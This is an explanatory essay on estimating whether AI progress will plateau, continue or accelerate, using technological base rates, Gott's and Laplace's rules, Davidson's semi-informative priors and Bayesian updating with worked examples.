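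The narrowest reference class for AI is general-purpose AI systems, which has one member. Wider classes include software, information technology and all technologies. Critics object that forecasters already know how past technologies developed, so each side will pick the class that supports its view. Someone who expects a plateau can point to airliners, which fly no faster today than in the 1960s, while someone who expects acceleration can point to a century of progress in computing.

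People can settle such disputes with enough data. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) treats the cases on which two models' predictions differ as a class of their own. Checking the outcomes in that class shows that at least one model is wrong. This works for loans or hospital patients, where there are thousands of cases, but a forecaster of AI has only one.

The best remaining reply to the critics is to name several reference classes, give each a weight and publish the weights. The weights still depend on judgment, but other people can see and dispute them.

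### How often progress has stopped

The research group AI Impacts collected cases of stalled progress in *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023), which covers 11 series, including the fuel efficiency of farm tractors, the land speed record and the highest temperature at which a material superconducts (carries electricity without resistance). The series contain 23 periods of progress, averaging 20 years, and 18 plateaus, averaging 21 years.

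These figures give a rough hazard rate, the chance per year that a trend ends, given that it has lasted so far. The periods of progress add up to about 460 years, so the rate is

18 / 460 ≈ 3.9% a year

The chance of getting through four years without a plateau is 0.961⁴, or about 85%, which leaves a 15% chance that one begins.

Eighteen plateaus are a small sample. A true rate anywhere from 2.3% to 6.2% a year, or roughly 9% to 22% over four years, could easily have produced that number by chance.

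The choice of series probably makes the rate too high. Eight of the 11 come from a study for which AI Impacts sought out technologies that might have advanced in jumps, and a record that advances in jumps tends to stay flat between them. Every series on the list also has a plateau or at least a slowdown, so technologies that never stalled are probably missing.

AI Impacts identified the plateaus by looking at charts, without statistical analysis. Progress in the energy of particle accelerators slowed twice but never stopped, and without those two cases the rate is 3.5%. No plateau on the list lasted less than five years, perhaps because short ones are hard to see on a chart that covers a century. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) found that flat years are a normal part of progress. It followed 25 technologies in markets such as lighting,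 printers and car batteries, and modelled each as a series of steps separated by flat periods. This model predicted the last five years of data better than the usual smooth curves. One flat year for AI would therefore be weak evidence of a plateau.

The plateaus are not independent either. Seven of the 18 began between 1935 and 1943, and AI Impacts suggests that the Second World War moved research to other priorities. Leaving out all seven gives 2.4% a year, or 9% over four years. That excludes too much, since a war could stop AI progress too, but seven plateaus with a shared cause should count for less than seven separate ones.

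Five of the 23 periods of progress were still going when the data ended. The calculation handles these properly by including their years without counting an ending. But it assumes that the chance of stopping is the same every year, however long the trend has lasted.

Calendar years may also be the wrong way to measure how much progress a technology has left. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that spending on computing was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Suppose that technologies stall after a certain growth in research effort, not a certain time, and that effort in the older fields grew 4% a year. Those fields had one plateau per 26 years of progress, over which effort would have grown 2.7-fold. At OpenAI's pace that growth takes 11 months, so AI should stall about once a year. But Anthropic's spending has grown about 90-fold since 2023,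 from $433 million to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion, and AI has not visibly stalled. Converting years to effort in this way must therefore be badly wrong, perhaps because greater effort also leads to the next method sooner. A milder version could still be right, in which case the 3.9% annual rate of plateaus is too low for AI.

A difference in demand supports the opposite conclusion. Some of the old records stopped rising because few people wanted them to. AI Impacts notes that cheaper fuel would have reduced the incentive to make tractors more efficient, and hardly anyone needs a car that breaks the land speed record. By contrast, customers still pay more for more capable AI.

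### How plateaus ended

Of the 18 plateaus on the list, 14 gave way to new progress. Three were still running when the data stopped, in tractors, steam power plants and the altitude reached by people, and a fourth, in locomotives, may have been. The plateaus lasted about 380 years in total, so they ended at a rate of 3.7% a year, about the same rate as periods of progress.

Another plateau, the longest on the list, ended in 2026. NASA (2026) reported that on 6 April the crew of Artemis II flew farther from Earth than anyone before them, breaking a record Apollo 13 set in 1970. But the planned maximum distance was less than 2% beyond the old record, so it is debatable whether progress has resumed.

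This record is evidence against the claim that AI will level off for good. It gives a ministry planning four years ahead less reason to rule out a plateau, because every plateau on the list lasted longer than that.

### Jumps worth a century of progress

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) also looked for sudden gains, and measured each one by how many years early it came. Suppose a record stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 a year. If the next reading, five years later, is 800, the gain equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, so it came 95 years early.

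In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) reported that ten events across 37 trends had each clearly brought more than a century of progress at once. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT, whereas a thousand years of work on earlier explosives had raised their power only from about 0.5 to 2 times that of TNT. The other events included the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first intercontinental missile.

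The investigation's main page reports such jumps in 12 of 38 trends, or 32%, which comes to about 0.1% a year per trend. AI Impacts calls its figures a loose upper bound because it picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. Two of the trends were about AI. One covered chess programs between 1984 and 2018, and the other involved AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that helped start the current wave of AI. Neither showed a jump of even ten years.

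Some jumps came from steady progress that the chosen measure did not register. Aeroplanes became faster from 1903 onwards, but this did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. When they reached that range in 1919, the record speed rose about fourfold. Anyone following the range of aeroplanes could have anticipated the jump. A test that counts only finished projects could produce a similar jump for AI.

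The size of a jump also depends on the curve fitted to earlier progress. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It came about 400 years early if ships had been growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years early if their growth had been speeding up along a hyperbola, which fits the warships of the time better.

A larger problem for forecasting AI is that AI Impacts measures these jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate. If the time horizon doubles every 3.5 months, a model that brought two years of progress at once would lengthen it more than 100-fold and still fall far short of the ten-year minimum for a jump. The low base rate of such jumps is therefore little reassurance that AI won't advance suddenly enough to matter.

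The base rate also depends on which class of technologies AI is compared with. *A prior for technological discontinuities* used 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that wasn't compiled with jumps in mind. Its author judged that 12 of them (24%) had a big jump, and guessed that about four (8%) would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. The author raised the estimate to 30% for AI, but admitted that the adjustment followed no principle. A commenter from AI Impacts suggested treating AI as a broad field, like robotics, instead of a single technology, and put the base rate for broad fields at 42%, compared with 8% for the same event in the author's list.

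### Trends that sped up

The acceleration story is mostly about a lasting increase in the rate of progress, which a single jump doesn't necessarily bring. AI Impacts notes several such increases. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a discovery in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterward. After the printing press reached Europe, the doubling time for the number of books produced fell from 104 years to 43.

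Some of the fastest spurts of technological progress soon ended in plateaus. The record temperature for superconductivity did not rise for 27 years after 1988. Lasers raised the maximum intensity of artificial light ten-billion-fold in 16 years, but it then stayed the same for 19 years. Jet-powered cars raised the land speed record in the 1960s, but it plateaued in 1970. An acceleration in AI would therefore not rule out a plateau a few years later.

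The best historical support for acceleration comes from information technology. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) studied storage, bandwidth and computing speed, measuring each by performance and by performance per dollar. Five of the six resulting series began in the nineteenth century. Statistical tests rejected constant exponential growth for all six, because doubling times had shrunk. The data could not show whether growth followed a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date, or two exponentials joined end to end.

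These trends lasted a century or more and spanned several generations of machinery, from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits. They are good evidence that a succession of methods can speed up progress for a long time, but much weaker evidence about whether a trend will speed up again within the next two or three years.

Progress on some parts of the computer has slowed as well. In 2014, Muehlhauser and Rieber pointed out in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* that processor clock speeds stopped growing exponentially in 2004. Makers of DRAM, a computer's main memory, used to quadruple the capacity of a chip every three years, but from 2006 to 2010 they only doubled it. Computations per dollar still grew exponentially, partly because chip makers put several processors on each chip. Someone who predicted a plateau in 2004 and someone who predicted steady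 growth could therefore both have been right about the same chip, depending on the measure.

At least four of AI Impacts' 38 trends sped up, compared with all six of Nagy and colleagues' series. The two groups looked for different things over different periods, so averaging their figures would be meaningless. A forecaster can reasonably conclude that lasting accelerations happen and are more common in computing than elsewhere, but has no usable rate per year.

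### How far trends stray

The assumption that trends continue steadily also needs a historical test. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected the costs of 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They went back to past years and forecast each technology's later costs by assuming that the average change over the previous five years would continue. They compared 6,391 of these forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, with the actual costs.

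They assumed that the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock, and that the shocks add up. The forecast error then has a variance of about

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

K is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is how many years ahead the forecast is, and m is how many years of data it uses. The first term in the bracket comes from future shocks. The second comes from misjudging the trend, which matters more for forecasts further ahead. With five years of data, the bracket is 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead and 30 for a forecast ten years ahead, so the typical error (the square root of the variance) is five times as large for the ten-year forecast.

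Actual forecast errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The main reason seems to be that good and bad years tend to come in runs. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for that, predicted and actual errors matched well. On this evidence, extending the recent trend is a sensible central forecast if it comes with wide error bars.

Faster technologies also had larger shocks. On average, K was about three quarters of the yearly improvement. This ratio allows a rough calculation for any fast-moving technology, whatever its exact speed. With seven years of data and typical shocks, Farmer and Lafond's fuller formula gives about a 5% chance of no net progress after four years, and about an 11% chance of less than a quarter of the progress the trend predicts. The 11% is fairly close to the 15% from the stalled series, although it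 uses different data and a different definition of failure.

Both figures are probably too low for technologies in general. Farmer and Lafond picked the 53 technologies using the whole record, including the years they were forecasting, and a forecaster at the time couldn't have known which ones would qualify. Also, 39 of the 53 are chemicals or metals, and many of those series come from a book published in 1972, so they end just before the 1973 oil crisis made many of the raw materials more expensive.

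AI may not belong in this class. The fastest technology in it, DNA sequencing, became about 2.3 times cheaper each year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance falls by a factor of about 3 to 1,000 a year. Software in general also seems to improve unusually fast. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), as summarised by the think tank ITIF, used patents to estimate rates of improvement in 1,757 areas of technology. More than 60% improved by less than 12.5% a year, but the 20 fastest were all software and improved by at least 142%. Applying the pattern for plastics and solar panels to AI means extending it well beyond the speeds for which there is data.

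### Technologies that went backwards

People have sometimes lost an ability they once had. The first Atlantic telegraph cable worked for about a month in 1858. When it failed, messages between London and New York again took more than a week by ship, and the next working cable came eight years later. Greeks stopped writing after their palaces fell around 1200 BC and started again about four centuries later, with a new alphabet. In the 2000s the United States struggled for years to reproduce a material for its nuclear warheads, code-named Fogbank, because it had kept few records from the 1980s and most of the experts had left.

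Crewed flight to the Moon also lapsed. The last Apollo crew returned in December 1972, and nobody went again until Artemis II flew around the Moon in April 2026. In *NASA's Artemis II mission launched four astronauts to the moon*, Drake (2026) calls it the first crewed Moon mission of this century. The United States had kept the drawings and the science but given up the funding, the factories and the trained crews.

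There is no systematic count of such losses, and some lost techniques must have left no trace. The nearest thing to a base rate comes from Farmer and Lafond's original 66 technologies. Only two, crude oil and nuclear electricity, became more expensive on average, and the rise was clear only for nuclear power. That puts the rate at about 3% at most, which probably overstates the loss of ability, since part of the extra cost of nuclear power paid for safety. Temporary setbacks are more common. For example, hard disks became more expensive for a while after floods damaged factories in Thailand in 2011.

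In most of these cases, people lost an ability after the organisations that maintained it lost their funding or fell apart. The closest parallel in AI would be the withdrawal of a model, not an AI winter, since AI kept improving during the winters. The history of technology has hardly any precedent for new models that are worse than old ones.

### Averaging three classes

Three reference classes give very different probabilities that frontier AI progress will stall before the end of 2030 and stay stalled for at least five years.

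The first class is AI Impacts' 11 series, which give 15% over four years.

The second class is growth spurts like the one AI may be going through now. In four of the 11 series, a rapid spurt ended in a plateau, after 19 years for the altitude reached by people, 16 for light intensity, 7 for land speed and 2 for superconductors. Four plateaus in 44 years imply a 9.1% chance of a plateau each year, or 32% over four years. This class is easy to manipulate. Including the spurt in book production after the printing press would add about 300 years with no recorded plateau and cut the four-year figure to less than 5%. But the data on books are so sparse that they could miss a plateau of several decades.

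The third class is the six information technology trends. Their records add up to at least 500 years, and Nagy and colleagues report no lasting stall in any of them. Counting one stall, to avoid a rate of zero, gives a stall rate of 0.2% a year, or about 1% over four years.

| Weight on the 11 series | Weight on growth spurts | Weight on information technology | Chance of a stall by the end of 2030 |
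|---|---|---|---|
| One third | One third | One third | 16% |
| 20% | 60% | 20% | 22% |
| 20% | 20% | 60% | 10% |

The second row might suit someone who thinks that AI progress depends on one or two recent methods, and the third someone who thinks that new methods will keep arriving, as they did in computing. Their odds differ by a factor of only about 2.6, so a single piece of moderately strong evidence could move one person's odds to the other's starting odds.

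Any weighted average of these classes falls between 1% and 32%. Someone who puts the chance of a stall at 80% must either name another class with a much higher rate or argue from evidence about AI itself. The first two classes give a 4% to 9% chance that a plateau begins during 2027. To raise that to 50%, a forecaster would need evidence about AI that is 10 to 25 times as likely if a plateau begins that year as if it does not.

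## Estimating how long a trend will last from its age

Base rates for AI depend on which past technologies a forecaster counts. Some forecasters avoid that choice by using only the age of the trend. They rely on Lindy's law, which holds that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. By this reasoning, a book that has been in print for 300 years will probably outlast one that has been in print for three.

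### Gott's rule

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. Because his visit came at no special time, he reasoned that there was a 50% chance it fell in the middle half of the Wall's life. The Wall would last another 24 years if a quarter of its life had passed, and another two years and eight months if three quarters had passed. Gott told a friend there was an even chance that the Wall's remaining life would be between those two figures, and it came down 20 years later. The physicist Carlton Caves quotes the story in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000) before attacking the method.

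The general rule takes only a few steps. Let x be the trend's age, T its total life and u the fraction of that life that has passed, so that T = x/u. If the present is a random moment in the trend's life, u is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The trend lasts at least y more years if x/u is at least x + y, which means that u is at most x/(x + y). Therefore

chance of lasting at least y more years = x / (x + y)

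In May 2026, Scott Alexander applied this rule to AI in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, partly in reply to the forecast by Ge and colleagues that growth was levelling off. He says the era of scaling, in which developers have improved AI largely by training bigger models, began in 2019. The trend was therefore seven years old, which gives it a 7/9 chance of lasting at least two more years and a 22% chance of ending sooner. Alexander offers this as a default for people who don't trust any detailed model of AI progress.

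Alexander also writes that the trend should continue for another seven years "on average". Seven years is the median, since the rule gives the trend a 7/(7 + 7), or one-half, chance of lasting at least that much longer. The mean is infinite because the rule gives so much weight to very long durations. If no trend could last more than another 100 years, the mean would be 19 years. With a limit of 1,000 years, it would be 35, and it keeps growing as the limit rises.

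In *The Lindy Effect*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2023) shows that a different rule makes the mean remaining lifetime equal to the age. The rule squares Gott's probability, so the chance of at least two more years falls from 7/9, or 78%, to (7/9)², or 60%. The median remaining lifetime is then just under three years. The mean and the median can't both always equal the age, so anyone who cites Lindy's law has to specify which one they are using.

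### When the trend began

The result also depends on the start date. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, another essay on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, offers several by listing landmarks in 2010, 2017, 2022 and 2024 on the way to today's models. The table applies Gott's rule to five possible starts.

| Trend | Approximate age | Chance it ends within two years | Chance it lasts at least four more years |
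|---|---|---|---|
| AI research since 1956 | 70 years | 3% | 95% |
| Deep learning since 2012 | 14 years | 12.5% | 78% |
| Scaling since 2019 | 7 years | 22% | 64% |
| Faster progress on Epoch AI's index since September 2024 | 2.25 years | 47% | 36% |
| Faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss since February 2026 | 10 months | 71% | 17% |

These percentages don't contradict each other, because they refer to different events. The faster progress since 2024 could end with a return to the older pace, for example, while deep learning kept improving. But a forecaster who says only that "the trend" will probably continue can choose almost any number in the table.

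Alexander's own wording points to a later start than 2019. The essay says a mysterious trend's age should be counted from the last time the trend changed shape. Epoch AI's index changed shape in 2024, so by that standard it has a 47% chance of changing again within two years, more than twice Alexander's figure.

### Laplace's rule of succession

Pierre-Simon Laplace reached almost the same formula two centuries ago without assuming a random visitor. He asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far.

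For a trend, suppose there is a fixed chance p each year that it ends, and that every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. The chance of surviving n years is (1 − p)ⁿ, and its average over all values of p is 1/(n + 1). The average for n + 1 years is 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that a trend which has already lasted n years will last another:

chance of one more year = (n + 1) / (n + 2)

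By Laplace's rule of succession, a trend that has lasted n years has a 1/(n + 2) chance of ending next year and an (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) chance of lasting at least m more years. A seven-year-old trend has a 20% chance of ending within two years. Counting in months instead of years raises this to 22%, the same as under Gott's rule.

Under this model, a trend's chance of ending each year, p, stays the same as the trend ages, but the observer learns more about p, as Ord explains. A trend with a 50% chance of ending each year would have had less than a 1% chance of lasting seven years, whereas one with a 5% chance of ending each year would have had a 70% chance. A trend's having lasted seven years is therefore strong evidence against a high p.

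Laplace's rule gives strange results for anything new. At the start, when n is 0, it gives a 50% chance that the trend will end in its first year, or in its first month if the forecaster counts in months. The choice of unit matters little once a trend is old.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Tom Davidson tried to repair this weakness in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He estimated when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, meaning programs that can do virtually any mental task as well as a person and at no greater cost. His method counts each year without AGI as a failed trial, and the same mathematics applies to waiting for a trend to end.

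AI research began as a field in 1956, so there had been 64 failed years by 2020. Laplace's rule then gives about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. Davidson rejected this figure because the same rule would have given the researchers of 1956 a 50% chance of success in their first year. The report replaces the 50% with a first-trial probability f. In its simplest form, after n failures,

chance of success on the next trial = 1 / (1/f + n)

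When f is one half, this is Laplace's rule. Davidson estimated that f was between 1/1,000 and 1/100, based on reference classes such as ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, and inventions that transform work and society. With f at 1/300, the chance of success in the 65th year is 1/364, and the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 4%.

Davidson also defined trials by measures other than years, counting one each time the total work done by AI researchers, or the computing power used to develop the largest systems, grew by a fixed percentage. The table shows how the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 changes with the definition of a trial.

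| What counts as a trial | Low f | Central f | High f | High f, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Growth in researchers' total work | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Growth in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The period from the end of 2020 to the end of 2036 added only 16 calendar years, but Davidson expected research work and computing power to grow fast, so there would be many more trials of those kinds. The report's weighted average probability of AGI by the end of 2036 was 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%. Davidson deliberately ignored how close researchers seemed to AGI, as if the forecaster had gone into isolation in 1956 and received only yearly figures on research inputs and the news that AGI hadn't arrived. The 8% is therefore not a forecast for someone who has seen the systems of 2026.

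A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, an illustrated summary from Epoch AI, called the method useless because a "first trial" has no clear meaning, let alone a sensible probability. Davidson had partly anticipated this objection, explaining that the trials need not exist because the method amounts to assigning probabilities to the total time, work or computing power that AGI will take. That answers the complaint about meaning, but choosing f is still a matter of judgment, and Davidson concedes that this choice affects the result more than any other input.

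The unit can matter even more for the end of a trend. Suppose a forecaster measures the age of scaling by all the computing power ever used to train frontier models, and that this total quadruples every year. In two years it will be 16 times as large, so Gott's rule gives the trend a 1/16 chance of lasting that long and a 94% chance of ending by then. In 2019 the same forecaster would have given it about one chance in 16,000 of lasting until 2026. Counting doublings of computing power instead brings the chance of ending within two years back to 22%, because doublings have come at a steady rate. The rule doesn't specify a unit, but seven years of further progress have made total computing power look like a very poor choice.

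### Whether the present is a random moment

Gott's derivation has a gap. Suppose every trend lasts exactly ten years. Half of all random visits fall in the first half of a trend's life, as Gott assumes. But a visitor who learns that the trend is seven years old knows it has three years left, while Gott's rule would still give it an even chance of lasting at least seven more. Caves (2008), in a second paper titled *Predicting future duration from present age*, uses the same reasoning to show that the random-moment assumption gives no basis for prediction once the observer knows the age. Any prediction has to come from a prior about how long such things last.

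Caves also worked out which prior produces Gott's rule. Under this prior, half of the trends that reach any given age will reach twice that age, whether the age is one minute or 1,000 years. The assumption is reasonable for someone who knows of no typical lifespan, and Caves accepts the rule only in that case.

In 1999 Caves listed 24 dogs belonging to members of a physics department. For each of the six dogs over ten years old, Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 that it would not live to twice its age, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. Gott declined. By mid-2008 all six had died, and none had reached twice its 1999 age.

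Gott replied that the rule applies to a dog picked at random from the whole list, not to the oldest ones. *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (Gott 2007) reports several tests on whole groups. One predicted, with 95% confidence, that each of the 313 heads of state and government in office on a day in 1993 would remain in office for between 1/39 and 39 times as long as they had already served. The prediction was right for 295, wrong for 17 and undecided for one. But a rule can be right about a group on average and still predict too little remaining life for puppies and too much for old dogs. A ministry has to plan for one trend whose age it roughly knows. The 95% range is also too wide to help it much, since for a seven-year-old trend it runs from about two months to 273 years.

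Gott would not use the rule at a wedding, because guests come specifically to see a marriage begin. The rule would imply that an hour-old marriage has an even chance of ending within the next hour. Similarly, people are discussing the faster fall in pretraining loss at OpenAI because it has just begun, so the 71% in the table deserves little weight.

People also start asking about a trend when it becomes striking. A commenter on the forum post *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* argued that far more people ask about AGI as it gets closer. If their number grows exponentially, half of everyone who ever asks does so within the last doubling before AGI arrives, so a typical asker should expect it soon. This argument has the same gap as Gott's. If interest grows only because the field gets older, a forecaster can learn only the field's age from the number of people asking, and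 already knows that age. The number is evidence that AGI is close only if people are responding to something else, such as real signs of its approach.

Picking the most striking of many trends causes a different bias. The trend that attracts attention is often the one that has recently grown fastest, and part of that speed may be luck, in which case its growth will tend to slow even if nothing about the technology has changed. This is a good reason to trust the pace since 2024 less than the longer record, but not a reason to expect the trend to stop.

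### What other knowledge adds

Gott agrees that better information can narrow the estimate. In May 1993 Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days, and the rule gave a 95% range of 3 to 4,953 more days. Using the records of earlier presidents narrowed the range to 72 to 4,295 days. Accounting for the two-term limit and the chances of death, resignation or defeat narrowed it to 226 to 2,796 days, and Clinton stayed in office for 2,795 more days.

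For AI, the record of other technologies can be used in the same way as the record of earlier presidents. If AI resembles the technologies in AI Impacts' list, which have a hazard rate of 3.9% a year, the chance of a plateau within two years is about 8%. AI's own seven years of progress hardly change this estimate, because the list already covers centuries. The 22% estimate is for someone who thinks the record of those technologies is irrelevant to AI.

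Limits on growth restrict how long a trend can last, as the two-term rule restricts a presidency. Under Gott's rule, a seven-year-old trend has a 23% chance of lasting another 24 years. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every seven months for that long, a 40-hour horizon would grow to roughly the age of the universe. The measure would become meaningless long before then, so this trend has an identifiable time scale. The electricity limit on training runs suggests a much shorter one.

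Ord shows that Lindy's law fails in the long run if the annual chance that a trend ends can't fall below some minimum. If war, regulation and financial crises together always carry at least a 3% annual risk of stopping the trend, its expected remaining life is at most about 33 years, however old it gets. The law also fails if the risk rises exponentially, as the risk of death does in old age. The risk may rise this way for AI progress, because AI uses up chips, electricity and data at an exponential rate.

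### Continuation against both kinds of change

Under Gott's rule, a trend is more likely than not to continue steadily over any period shorter than its age, but the rule doesn't show whether a plateau or an acceleration is more likely. An exponential trend ends when its growth rate changes, and the rate can go up as well as down, so the 22% includes every kind of change.

The last time the trend broke, progress sped up. In September 2024 the scaling era was about five years old, so the rule gave a 29% chance that its trend would end within two years. It ended almost at once, when reasoning models more than doubled the rate of improvement on Epoch AI's index. Anyone who had read the 29% as the chance of a plateau would have prepared for progress to stall when it was about to speed up.

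The trend's age therefore doesn't support the expectation that AI research will speed itself up. A 22% prior is too low for a confident forecast of either a plateau or a new acceleration by the end of 2028, so both forecasts need evidence about causes.

### Alexander's burden of proof

Alexander argues that the burden of proof is on people who say AI will never reach some frightening level of ability, and that they should either present a model of AI progress or explain why their default isn't Lindy's law. The demand is reasonable when someone confidently predicts a plateau soon. To move from a 22% chance that the trend ends within two years to an 80% chance, that person needs evidence at least 14 times as likely if the trend ends by then as if it doesn't. Saying that AI will never reach that level requires still more evidence, because progress can resume after a plateau, as it did in most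 of AI Impacts' cases.

The argument is weaker for levels further away. If the trend would take ten more years to reach the frightening level, Gott's rule gives a seven-year-old trend a 41% chance of lasting that long, so the trend is more likely to break first. The chance falls to 50% at seven more years for a trend that began in 2019, and at two and a quarter more years for one that began in September 2024. With the later start, evidence 4.5 times as likely if the trend breaks within two years as if it doesn't could be enough to justify an 80% forecast of a break in that period.

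The burden therefore depends on the date, the level and the trend, and people who expect the trend to continue carry part of it. In *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials*, a follow-up to a reply to Alexander, Runchey asks these people to say in advance what would make them abandon an exponential instead of just adjusting its doubling time. Runchey's example is the physicist Didier Sornette's model of financial bubbles, which predicts a sudden change within a range of dates and fails if none comes in that range. Runchey has not fitted the model to METR's time horizons, and thinks the series is too short for its seven parameters.

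Gott's rule can't meet Runchey's standard for a single trend, because its 95% range includes both an end next spring and an end in two centuries. Someone who extrapolates METR's recent pace can easily meet the standard by agreeing to give up the 3.5-month doubling time if the longest horizon is still below 160 hours at the end of 2027. A horizon that short would mean fewer than two doublings in 13 months.

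## How to update when new evidence arrives

A forecaster can get starting probabilities for the rival stories from the record of other technologies and from the age of a trend. When a new result comes in, Bayes' rule determines how far to move them. The resident who saw a wet street only had to weigh rain against no rain, but an AI forecaster has several stories and a measurement that can take many values, so the forecaster first has to estimate how probable each value would be if each story were true.

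### Three stories and one result

The numbers in this example are invented. A forecaster plans to measure how many points the best score on Epoch AI's index gains in a year. Each story predicts a bell curve with mean m and spread s, and about two thirds of results should fall within s of the mean. At the end of the year the gain is 18. The height of a story's curve at 18 shows how strongly the story predicted that result:

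height = e^(−(18 − m)² / (2s²)) / (s√(2π))

The forecaster multiplies each prior by the height, adds the three products to get about 0.042, and divides each product by that total so that the new probabilities sum to 100%.

| Story | Mean | Spread | Prior | Height at 18 | Prior × height | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau now | 3 | 4 | 20% | 0.00009 | 0.00002 | 0.04% |
| Steady continuation | 14 | 4 | 50% | 0.0605 | 0.0302 | 71% |
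| Acceleration | 24 | 6 | 30% | 0.0403 | 0.0121 | 29% |

The result is one spread away from the mean for both continuation and acceleration. It still favours continuation, because acceleration distributes its probability over a wider range and so makes this result less likely. A gain above about 19 would have favoured acceleration.

The plateau's 0.04% depends heavily on the use of bell curves, which give too little probability to results far from the mean. With a fatter-tailed curve (Student's t with three degrees of freedom and the same means and scales), the plateau keeps about 1.5%, nearly 40 times as much. The forecaster should mostly drop it either way, but it has a realistic chance of recovering only at 1.5%.

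Suppose the forecaster splits the 50% for continuation, leaving 30% there and giving 20% to a new story, "plateau in three years". Both stories predict the same gain for this year, so they end it at 43% and 29%, still in the ratio of 3 to 2. The probability of the later plateau rises from 20% to 29% because it gains part of what the immediate plateau loses. A fast year is therefore no evidence against a plateau in three years. To tell continuation from the later plateau, the forecaster needs a measurement for which they predict different results.

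### Room for an unknown story

The calculation assumes that one of the listed stories is true. A gain of 45 would have been unlikely under all three original stories, but it would have been least unlikely under acceleration, so the probability of acceleration would have ended up above 99.9%.

A forecaster can avoid this by reserving some probability for stories nobody has thought of. Suppose these get 5%, spread evenly over gains from 0 to 60, and the other priors shrink in proportion. After a gain of 18, the reserve falls to 2%, because the known stories predicted that result well. After a gain of 45, it rises to 95%, and the forecaster should look for a new explanation. The 5% is a guess, but the reserve has to start above zero because no evidence can raise a probability of zero.

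### Evidence that overlaps

A forecaster can multiply the likelihood ratios from several results only if, under each account, one result gives no information about the others. Otherwise, the forecaster has to estimate how probable the second result was under each account, given the first. For example, if two newspapers print the same agency report, the second adds no evidence.

For bell curves there is a simple correction. Take n equally reliable measures whose errors have a correlation of ρ with each other. To combine them, add the logarithms of their likelihood ratios and divide by

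1 + (n − 1)ρ

Four benchmarks that each favour acceleration by 3 to 1 would together favour it by 81 to 1 if their errors were independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the logarithm of that ratio is divided by 3.4, and the combined ratio falls to 3.6 to 1, little more than one benchmark gives alone.

### Updates a forecaster can see coming

People often think that a careful forecaster should never be able to predict the direction of the next update. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay about existential risk from AI, explains why this is wrong. Someone who is 99% sure that a candidate won an election, and is about to read the result, should expect to become more confident. There is a 99% chance of rising one point and a 1% chance of falling 99 points, and these balance. The rule concerns the average:

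average of the possible new probabilities = present probability

At AI Impacts' yearly rate of 3.9%, a plateau has a 15% chance of starting within four years. If the first year passes without one, the chance for the remaining three years is 11%. A forecaster can expect this drop because it offsets the 3.9% chance that a plateau starts in the first year, which would raise the probability to 100%.

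A forecaster's current probability should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. People often break this rule by reacting strongly to evidence they already expected. Suppose someone gives acceleration a 20% probability, is 90% sure that a new model will set a record next spring, and knows that such a record would move them to 40%. The average of their future probabilities is then at least 0.9 × 40%, or 36%, which is well above 20%. They should either raise their probability now or update less if the record is set.

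Carlsmith reports making this mistake. He had estimated a 5% risk of catastrophe from AI by 2070 and a 65% chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then. Together these implied a risk of only about 8% once such systems existed, but he expected to be much more frightened than that when he saw one. He concluded that the 5% had been too low.

The rule also limits how likely a large change can be. A forecaster should give at most a 1/x chance that their probability will ever grow x-fold. Someone who puts acceleration at 5% should be at least 90% sure that their estimate will never reach 50%, because a chance above 10% of reaching it would pull the average of their expected future estimates above 5%. The same limit applies to someone who puts acceleration at 95% and everything else at 5%.

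### A jump or a new rate

In the invented example, acceleration meant a lasting increase in the rate of progress. Most of the evidence from 2026 consists of a few good results in quick succession, which a one-time jump can also produce. After a jump, progress stays a constant distance above the old trend line, whereas the distance keeps growing if the rate has increased.

In the spring, Anthropic's Mythos model showed about six months' worth of progress in two months on Anthropic's own version of the index. Todd considered four explanations in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* One was that Mythos was a fluke, in which case later models should fall back to the old trend line. Another was that Anthropic had made an unusually large increase in computing power, in which case later models should run parallel to that line. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its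 predecessor, which suggests a much larger model.

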